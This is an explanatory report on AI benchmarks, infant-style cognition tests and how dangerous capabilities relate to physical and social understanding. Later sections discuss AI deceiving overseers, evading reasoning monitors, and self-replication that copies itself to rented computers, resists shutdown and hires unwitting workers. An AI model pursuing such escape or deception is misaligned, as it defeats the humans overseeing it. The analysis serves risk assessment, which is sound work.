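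A system can also make some progress with very little understanding. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the image. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, which were different from those in the final test, mostly by making informed guesses about where to click. The low scores in March were not good evidence that the leading models lacked object permanence, and a high score later would not show that they had gained it.

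### How GPT-6 Astra learned the games

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of managing context, the information a model has available as it works.

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In OpenAI's set-up, its earlier reasoning also remains available, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's set-up, compared with 35.2% in the standard one. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so OpenAI's set-up is in one respect the fairer comparison. But ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too.

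Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, a little like algebra. The notes recorded where things were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. One gives the turn number followed by "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. Others recorded the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to extend or shorten them. With the rules written down, Astra could plan a solution instead of searching for one by trial and error.

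The researchers also gave Astra a separate set-up in which it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, another for moving guards, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Gopnik's distinction between passing on information and finding things out is hard to maintain here, because nobody had told Astra the rules and it tested its own guesses about them.

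ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from AI, since even an AI that solved a game might have to explore much more than a person would. With OpenAI's set-up, Astra instead used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has worked out the rules generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

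Astra needed few actions but a lot of computing. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Unlike most of life, the games also have rules that never change and levels with a definite end. ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

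### Why the scores rose

ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for models released from June 2026 onwards. The table below adds the March score for comparison. ARC-AGI-2 is an older test in which a model works out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and does not need to explore.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
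| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Part of the jump from 30% to nearly 100% in six weeks came from a change in how ARC Prize ran the test. ARC Prize introduced the second set-up with Astra, so the July scores probably come from the standard one. If so, the comparable scores are 0.5% in March, 7.78% and then 30.16% in July, and 62.7% in September. The squared scoring also magnifies progress, because a model that cuts its actions from twice the human number to the human number quadruples its score. Even allowing for both effects, the models became much better at the games in half a year.

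Some of that is probably general improvement, since models also got better at tasks that look quite different, such as drawing floor plans. A company would not expect that gain from training only on coloured grids. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent draws the floor plan of each of 50 flats from about 20 photographs per flat. Random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, ranks much lower.

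But the scores haven't all risen together, as they should if the improvement were general. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small is within about two points of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, but on the ARC-AGI-3 games it scores 2.55% to Sonnet's 72.44%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, and its October version scores 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Yet Inkling and DeepSeek both score above 92% on BabyVision with Python. A model can evidently become very good at problems that use still pictures and have definite answers while remaining poor at finding out how something works.

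Targeted training could produce this pattern. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer might do it for the older ARC tests. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of practice puzzles. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

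Chen and colleagues trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on 1,400 visual puzzles similar to BabyVision's, rewarding it for right answers. Its overall BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score for following lines and paths fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suspect this is because the training mostly encourages longer reasoning in words, which helps little with following a tangled line. This small amount of practice clearly doesn't explain scores above 80%, but much more might, and trial-and-error training on the scale Moonshot describes could easily include visual puzzles.

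Leakage is a greater worry for BabyVision than for ARC-AGI-3. Chen and colleagues published BabyVision's questions and answers in January, so they may be in the training data of any model trained since. Testing the models on new questions of the same types would show how much of the rise is real. Until someone does, the later BabyVision scores are weaker evidence than they look. ARC Prize keeps the 55 games behind its main scores private and deliberately made them different from the 25 it published. Companies' models do receive the private games during testing, which carries a small risk of leakage, but leaks are unlikely to explain why several companies' models passed 96% within ten weeks. Practice on similar games could still have contributed.

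The last explanation is tool use. NVIDIA reports Kimi K3's scores with and without tools on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about pictures, and they differ by only 1.8 points. Python should help much more with BabyVision's mazes and shape matching, but there is no such pair of scores for that test. Using tools more often also doesn't guarantee better answers. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models code and image tools for 161 questions about scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher, 60% to 59%. The best model scored 64%, so images that require expertise are still hard for models.

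The gains on ARC-AGI-3 most likely reflect a real improvement in exploring and planning, with better memory accounting for much of the final third. On BabyVision, Python, leaked questions and training on similar puzzles may each have contributed a good deal, but the published scores can't separate their effects.

Failing BabyVision or ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026 did not predict failure by the end of the year. We can't assume that every such gap will close quickly, since scores on IntPhys 2 have barely moved for models without special training, though hardly anyone has tested the newest multimodal models on it. A computer can check answers to BabyVision and ARC-AGI-3, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of similar tasks. When a model fails a child's test, whether its developer can easily train it on similar tasks matters more for forecasting than the age at which children succeed.

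### Learning physics from a week of video

Passing a test doesn't show how efficiently a system learned, which is what interests LeCun most. His V-JEPA models learn from ordinary video, without labels that identify objects. During training, the software hides large parts of a clip, and the network predicts the internal code for those parts. A second, slowly updated copy of the network receives the whole clip and produces the code that the first should have predicted.

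In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested whether this was enough to produce the expectations infants show. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* reports that V-JEPA could usually tell possible events from impossible ones on the original IntPhys. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that answered in words, were much closer to chance. Even a V-JEPA model trained on only a week of unique video did better than chance. Garrido and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea that core knowledge has to be built in.

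A young baby is awake for about eight hours a day, or around 600 hours by two and a half months, the youngest age at which a study has found an expectation about solid objects. The week of video used to train V-JEPA is 168 hours. If babies learned as V-JEPA does, they would have had time to learn at least some of these expectations by watching. The early appearance of an ability is therefore weaker evidence that it is innate than it once seemed.

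In some ways, the comparison makes the network look better than it is. The network could go over the same footage many times, people had chosen what to film, and doing better than chance is a long way from reliable knowledge. The doubts about how to interpret V-JEPA's surprise also apply here. Training on more video has not solved the problem either. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, over a century of continuous footage, but it scored only 57.5% on the main set of IntPhys 2.

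### Through a child's eyes

Some researchers think the kind of video matters as much as the amount, so they train models on what children see. The best-known collection, SAYCam, comes from three children who wore head cameras for about two hours a week from roughly six months to two and a half years of age. BabyView, a newer collection, covers more families and has sharper pictures, a wider view and sensors that record how the child's head moves.

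Models that learn from these recordings have so far been fairly weak. When the BabyView team trained vision and language models on its footage, the models improved with more footage but did worse than models trained on curated datasets, especially in vision. Video models trained on children's footage have also done poorly on IntPhys 2, but this is weak evidence against the footage, because V-JEPA 2 also did poorly after training on vastly more data.

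A head camera also leaves out much of a child's experience. SAYCam begins at about six months, when infants already show several of the expectations that researchers want a model to learn. The camera records what is in front of the child, but not which part the child is looking at. Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, is trying to record that as well. The headgear in his laboratory has one camera facing outwards and two pointing at the baby's eyes (Oppenheimer, 2026, *Baby Geniuses*). Parents wear eye trackers too, and the laboratory is a furnished apartment with nearly 30 cameras in its walls and ceiling.

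Even with recordings like these, a model would only be observing someone else's choices. A baby who drops a spoon sees the result of its own action and can do it again, while a model that learns from the video cannot choose to drop the spoon. Dupoux and colleagues call learning by observation System A and learning by action System B. Weak results from head-camera models may therefore reflect the lack of action, the learning method or the small amount of footage, and nobody has yet separated the three.

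### How many words does a learner need?

The difference in efficiency looks greatest for language. The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on a childlike amount of text, limited training data to 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the early teens. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), around 100,000 times as much.

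Language models may not need trillions of words for everything they learn. The winning entries in the first BabyLM challenge, trained on at most 100 million words, did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding. The winning models went over their text many times, which a child can't do with past conversations. And 100 million words would not contain enough facts for a model to answer questions about law or chemistry. Much of the difference between a child's input and a large model's therefore reflects how much we expect the model to know.

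A child also has more than words to learn from. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a small network on 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child, with transcripts of what people said. The network learned to link words with what was in view when someone said them. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, did only slightly better. So a general learning method can acquire some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience. Children also learn to use those words in sentences, which this network couldn't do.

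LeCun's claim that a four-year-old has taken in as much data as the largest language model seems to contradict the figure of 100,000, but he is counting something else. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves together have two million fibres and each carries about one byte a second, the total is:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, takes in roughly 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A child's visual input comes to a similar total, so by that measure the child and the model are about equally efficient, whereas the child is 100,000 times more efficient if we count only words. Neither byte total is a good measure of how much there was to learn, because most of the child's input consists of slightly different views of the same rooms and people.

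### Does slow learning matter after training?

Training happens before anyone uses the model, however inefficient it was. A developer pays for it once and can then run many copies, each with everything the original learned, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. Needing a thousand lifetimes of text to become a good programmer doesn't make a model worse at programming, so slow learning limits how soon a model gains a skill more than how well it uses that skill once trained.

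The remaining question is how quickly a trained system can learn something new, and Astra learned quickly on ARC-AGI-3. Its training used far more text than any person could read, but it then worked out most of the games in fewer actions than people needed. Its parameters did not change while it played, and the rules it learned were in its notes and recent reasoning. Lake and colleagues had explained people's quick learning in much the same way, by how much people already know when they start.

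V-JEPA 2 shows that a system can learn slowly at first and much faster later, including on physical tasks. Meta trained it on a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then pick up and move objects with arms in laboratories that had not contributed any of the recordings. Without the earlier training, 62 hours would have been far too little. The tasks were simple, and people still learn most manual skills more reliably.

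Slow learning still limits models when a new task has little in common with their training and useful experience is scarce. A robot, for example, can't safely learn to avoid accidents by having thousands of them. Models also lose what they learn during a task unless they or their software save it, which is the part of Dupoux and colleagues' complaint that still applies. Notes can save a rule that fits into a few lines, as Astra's did, but they may not be able to capture a skill that takes months of practice. For that, the developer would probably have to train the model again.

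## Which dangerous capabilities need an understanding of objects or other minds?

An AI system's weakness at a task children can do makes it safer only if causing some harm requires the same ability and no person or ordinary software can supply that ability. Some dangers meet both conditions and others meet neither, so each danger has to be assessed separately.

### What AI companies test for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each list capabilities that would call for extra safeguards. OpenAI's list dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

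| Danger | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Speeding up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating people | No | Exploratory | No |
| Escaping human control | Sabotage by AI systems | Stealth and awareness of its situation | Under research |

None of the three lists includes object permanence, intuitive physics or an understanding of false beliefs. Their absence from Google's list is notable because Google defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a given route. Google also looks at some abilities that contribute to many dangers, such as agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding.

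The lists could be incomplete. OpenAI tracks a capability only if someone can describe how it would lead to severe harm, which is hard to do for an ability as general as knowing that hidden objects persist. The lists also reflect what AI is good at now. Anthropic names robotics as a field in which automated research could threaten international security, but for now it tests only for automated AI research, partly because AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems.

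### Breaking into computers

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. Both steps consist of reading and writing code. A larger attack adds similar steps, such as moving from one machine on a network to another.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, on which the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit writing, and the evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but they were probably spending much more on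 the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

None of the benchmarks in the index involves a physical object. The most realistic ones are simulated networks on which a model must complete a whole attack by itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on this kind of test. On one network, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

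Attackers also do harm with weaker models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but used no new techniques.

Physical knowledge can matter if the aim is to damage machinery. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing how fast they spun, so its makers had to know what a centrifuge can withstand. But a model can learn this kind of engineering knowledge from text. Many attacks also begin by tricking an employee, which may require some understanding of people.

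### Speeding up AI research

AI research also happens mostly on computers, although people build and maintain the data centres. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

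Because progress compounds, doubling its pace more than doubles the yearly gain. In an example from Anthropic, better algorithms and more computing power together normally have the same effect as multiplying computing power by nine each year. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9 × 9 = 81.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's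 July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, because of what it expected from future models.

The main doubt about these results is whether they extend to messier work without clear answers. Difficulty with such work would be a different weakness from failing to track hidden objects. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Faster AI research could also remove the physical weaknesses that limit other dangers, for example by producing better software for robots. Similarly, Anthropic says it watches for faster AI research because the other threats on its list could then develop very quickly.

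### Changing people's minds

Persuasion seems much more likely than hacking to depend on understanding other minds. The best evidence comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much more their ratings moved than those of people who had a neutral chat.

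| Persuader | Shift in points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they did not improve significantly. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

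Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. People who relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

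So the AI probably didn't win by understanding people better. It may still need some understanding of people to persuade them at all, since the slowed-down version matched champion debaters and had to respond to what each person wrote. The researchers had also told the AI to rely on information, so the experiment can't show how persuasive a model could be if it studied the person it was trying to persuade. The six models they used included ChatGPT-4o, and GPT-4o did badly on CoreCognition's perspective-taking questions. Those questions use pictures, so this is at most a hint that a model can persuade people while being poor at working out what they can see.

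In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the average shift had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Small lasting effects could still matter if people talk to persuasive AI often.

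### False beliefs and deception

False-belief stories, like the earlier one about keys moved from a drawer, began as a test for children. In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children one about a boy whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out. At around four, children usually begin to predict correctly where he will look. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult searched in a place that didn't match her false belief. Other laboratories have struggled to replicate several infant results of this kind, so psychologists still disagree about how early children understand false beliefs.

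Language models have been able to pass story versions of the false-belief test for years. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks in 2023, about as many as six-year-olds. To get credit for a task, a model also had to pass control stories in which nobody held a false belief. But Tomer Ullman showed the same year that small changes to the stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. For example, it might say that someone would be wrong about what was in a bag even when the bag was transparent.

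Later tests measured whether models use what they know about beliefs. In one story from *SimpleToM* (2024), a shopper picks up a sealed tube of mouldy crisps. In stories like this, GPT-4o nearly always recognised what the character didn't know, but it correctly predicted what the character would do next only about half the time. *The Decrypto Benchmark* (2025) adapts two classic psychology experiments to a word game in which teammates exchange clues while an opponent listens. Reasoning models did worse on these experiments than older models did. Newer models have since been released and could do much better.

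Planned deception uses the ability these tests measure. To hide something from an overseer, a system has to keep track of what the overseer has seen and predict what the overseer will conclude. If a system consistently failed every form of the test, that would be mildly reassuring about this kind of deception. Language models passed the simplest forms long ago, so we no longer have that reassurance. Passing isn't a warning sign either, because almost every five-year-old passes.

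A system can also mislead people without modelling their beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. A model that makes many confident claims, some of them wrong, can therefore mislead people without planning to.

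The companies test for something more specific. Google tracks whether a model can find out relevant details of its own situation and get around basic oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its main framework, describes three tiers for loss of control. At the lowest, a model deceives only in narrow situations with heavy prompting. At the second, it reliably avoids detection, even by a system that monitors its written reasoning. At the third, such monitoring can't reliably show whether the model is evading human control. The overseer is often a program, so a model would need to know about logs and monitoring software, and false-belief stories about cupboards don't test that knowledge. A better test gives the model work to do under supervision and checks whether it hides anything.

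### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials and skilled laboratory work. A model can supply knowledge in text, but someone has to do the laboratory work. OpenAI's framework includes help with laboratory work in its definition of biological capability, and a model reaches the first threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice. Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that help people with a basic technical background, and another for models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need.

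Every adult already has an infant's physical knowledge, such as that a container holds liquid and that a dropped flask will fall. Novices instead lack practice, including the ability to recognise from how something looks that a procedure has gone wrong. A model that could watch them work and correct them might supply some of this, but it would need good vision and specialist knowledge. Current models still have difficulty with this, as their scores on the VIALS-AA questions about scientific images show.

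Two controlled studies published in 2026 suggest that AI helps novices much more with computer-based biology problems than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on the computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work on harmless stand-in tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

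Those percentages represent only four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest disadvantage to more than double the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and a better model might help more. For now, hands-on skill appears to be a real obstacle, and a test of object permanence would not measure it.

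The obstacle would matter less if machines did the laboratory work. OpenAI's highest biological threshold includes a model that can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human help. Laboratory machines usually keep samples in fixed positions, so the model controlling them needs much less understanding of objects than a robot in a kitchen. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI points to other physical barriers, such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment, which better understanding would not remove.

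### Robots, vehicles and weapons

Intuitive physics matters most for machines that move among people and objects. In *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) at Meta write that they think a robot has to plan its individual movements and the order of its actions, and needs some idea of what the people around it want. They list IntPhys 2, a test descended from infant studies, among the benchmarks for this work. They also report that models combining vision and language planned physical actions better than text-only models, but still invented steps.

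A poor score on an infant test doesn't rule out useful abilities. V-JEPA 2 scored poorly on IntPhys 2 but could still move objects with a robot arm. Moving a cup that stays in view is a different problem from predicting what happens to one behind a screen. A robot that clears a table has to do both, because its own arm and the other dishes will keep hiding things.

Engineers can supply some of what a driverless car's model lacks by adding separate software to track hidden objects, but this works best in situations they anticipated. A sheet of glass or a mattress sliding off a lorry is harder to plan for, and failing to handle it could kill someone.

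Weapons need less understanding than household robots. A land mine can kill by detecting only pressure, and a missile can fly to coordinates a person has chosen. Drones that follow remote commands or fixed instructions aren't true AI agents according to Fung and colleagues, but such drones can still be deadly because a person supplies the judgement. A weapon that searched a city for its own targets would need to keep track of people who moved behind walls and tell targets from bystanders. Poor understanding would make that weapon less effective and more likely to kill the wrong people.

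### Running without people

OpenAI lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an area for research. The term refers to a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, whether on someone's instructions or on its own initiative. The model could do most of this through software. It might copy itself to rented computers and pay for them with earned or stolen money. The data centre's staff would keep the power on and replace broken parts, as they do for every customer.

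A system that had to manage without human help would face a much harder problem. Chips fail, cooling systems leak, and power stations need fuel and repairs. New chips come from factories that depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. Robots would have to do all of this work, much of it in places designed for human hands, and cope with breakdowns nobody had planned for. If the system got rid of people before it had such robots, no one would be left to keep it running. An infant's understanding of objects would be only a small part of what the robots needed.

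People could supply the labour an AI system lacks without knowing they were helping it. A system with money could hire them through ordinary companies, and the results on persuasion suggest that it could also argue its case well. Nobody has tested whether an AI system could run a power grid or a chip factory this way, so we can only estimate by reasoning about what the work requires. Whether a shortage of such labour would delay a long plan is a separate question.

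The table compares the dangers by what they require and how good the evidence is.

| Danger | Need for physical understanding | Need to understand other minds | Who or what can fill the gap | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | Very little | Some, for tricking staff | A human attacker | Strong: benchmarks and real attacks |
| Faster AI research | Very little | Little | Human researchers and technicians | Moderate: one detailed study, heavily redacted |
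| Persuasion | None | Some, amount unclear | Large volumes of claims | Strong for short text conversations |
| Deceiving overseers | None | Probably some | Knowledge of the monitoring system | Weak: false-belief tests measure something narrower |
| Biological weapons | Considerable, in the laboratory | Little | A person's hands, or automated equipment | Moderate: small trial with older models |
| Robots and vehicles | High | Some, around people | Tracking software, maps or a remote operator | Moderate: ability varies widely by task |
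| Weapons | Low with a human operator, high without | Some, if choosing its own targets | A human operator | Mostly reasoning |
| Running without people | Very high | Little, unless it recruits helpers | Paid or deceived workers | Reasoning only |

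## Does an uneven profile make AI more or less dangerous?

Two AI systems can have the same average ability and pose different dangers. One might be fairly competent at everything, while the other writes excellent software exploits but can't tell when its plan has gone wrong. Some researchers think the uneven system is safer, because it needs people to make up for its weaknesses. Others think it is more dangerous, because it is very capable but has poor judgement.

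### Measuring unevenness

To calculate their jaggedness index, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first compare a model with people on each task:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z of 2 means the model scores two standard deviations above the human average. The values are then clipped, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3, to keep one extreme score from dominating the rest. The index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped values.

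Their worked example has only two tasks, a mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. With two tasks, J is simply half the distance between the two values of z:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro: (1.99 − (−1.02)) / 2 = 1.50
- Gemini 3 Pro: (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91

By this measure the newer model is smoother, because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics. But the result depends on which tasks go into the index. Suppose we add a third task on which both models are two standard deviations below people (an invented figure):

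| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | J, two tasks | J with a third task at −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 1.76 |

Now the newer model is slightly more jagged than the older one. Anyone who wanted to show that AI was becoming more or less jagged could probably find tasks to support either claim.

The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues compare the models with expert competitors in mathematics but with ordinary people on the puzzles. Most adults would do far worse than the competitors, so using ordinary people for mathematics too would probably raise both mathematics values to the limit of 3. The index for Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be about 2.0.

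Clipping creates a different problem as models improve. A later model might have a z of 8 in mathematics and 3.5 on the puzzles. Its J would be 2.25 without clipping, but clipping reduces both values to 3 and J to 0, so a very uneven model would look perfectly smooth. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the best 1% or 0.1% of people. Wherever the limit is set, the index doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the human range, which could matter a great deal if the skill is finding software flaws.

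The index also doesn't show how capable a model is overall or which of its abilities are high. A model that fails at everything and one that beats everyone at everything can both score 0. Morris and colleagues describe two imaginary models, one that is very persuasive but often wrong, and one that is good at hacking and easy to trick into ignoring its safety rules. The two could have the same index, so the full profile is a better guide to danger than the index alone.

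In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated such profiles for six models from Google and OpenAI. They rated about 19,500 existing test questions by how much they demanded of each of eight abilities, then inferred each model's abilities from the questions it got right. The six profiles were similar in shape. On average, factual knowledge was the strongest ability and object permanence the weakest.

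The models' weaker results on object permanence are at most indirect evidence that AI lacks an infant's foundations, because the questions were mostly text and a model never had to watch anything disappear. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that levels are comparable across abilities, so it is hard to say how much weaker object permanence was. It was also the ability they found hardest to separate statistically from the others. Most of the six models were small or old, and even the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, now has successors.

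### A plan fails at its weakest step

A system that acts alone has to get through every necessary step of its plan. Suppose a plan has eleven steps, and the system succeeds 99% of the time at ten of them but only 20% of the time at the other. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is:

0.99¹⁰ × 0.20 ≈ 0.18

Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may be less likely to escape human control than a smooth one. Such a specialist would still need people to get it past its weak points, and those people could see what it was doing.

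But if someone else does the hard step with 99% reliability, the chance of success rises to about 90%. The table compares this system with an even one that is about 92% reliable at every step, which is this system's average.

| System | Alone | With help on its weakest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven: ten steps at 99%, one at 20% | 18% | 90% |
| Even: eleven steps at about 92% | 39% | 42% |

An uneven profile makes an AI system safer when it works alone but much more dangerous when it has a helper. A criminal who uses AI is already a helper, so unevenness is little reason to worry less about deliberate misuse. Google DeepMind's advice on testing models for extreme risks similarly says that an AI system "doesn't need to provide all the ingredients" of a disaster.

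Software can also make up for a model's weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues point out that a program that keeps track of what is happening in the background effectively gives a model object permanence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the term "capability contortions" for strengths that developers use to make up for a weakness, such as having a model search stored documents because it can't form lasting memories. It warns that these workarounds create a brittle illusion of general ability. That is a good reason not to call the system generally intelligent, but a brittle workaround can still get an attacker past the one step that was blocking them.

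The system might also try again. If it can recognise failure and nothing stops it from repeating the difficult step, ten attempts with a 20% chance each give it an 89% chance of at least one success, and give the whole plan an 81% chance. Someone guessing at a flaw in software can often retry like this, but a robot that drops a flask of something lethal can't.

Tests on real work give some evidence about whether a single weak step decides the outcome. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. It succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

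*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. If every hour of work carried a similar risk of failure, success rates would have fallen. Models could finish hours' worth of coding or digital art in minutes, yet failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a game in real time. We'd expect this pattern if the outcome depends mainly on whether a project includes something the model can't do. But human hours are only a rough guide to how many steps a model needs, so the evidence for the weakest-step argument is suggestive at best.

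Prunty and colleagues add that tasks differ in how much one ability can make up for another. Good planning can compensate for a poor memory for errands, but someone who has never learned to work a car's controls can't drive, even with excellent spatial reasoning. In their model, weak abilities act partly as bottlenecks. They chose that setting because it worked well on simulated data, and nobody has yet checked whether real tasks work the same way.

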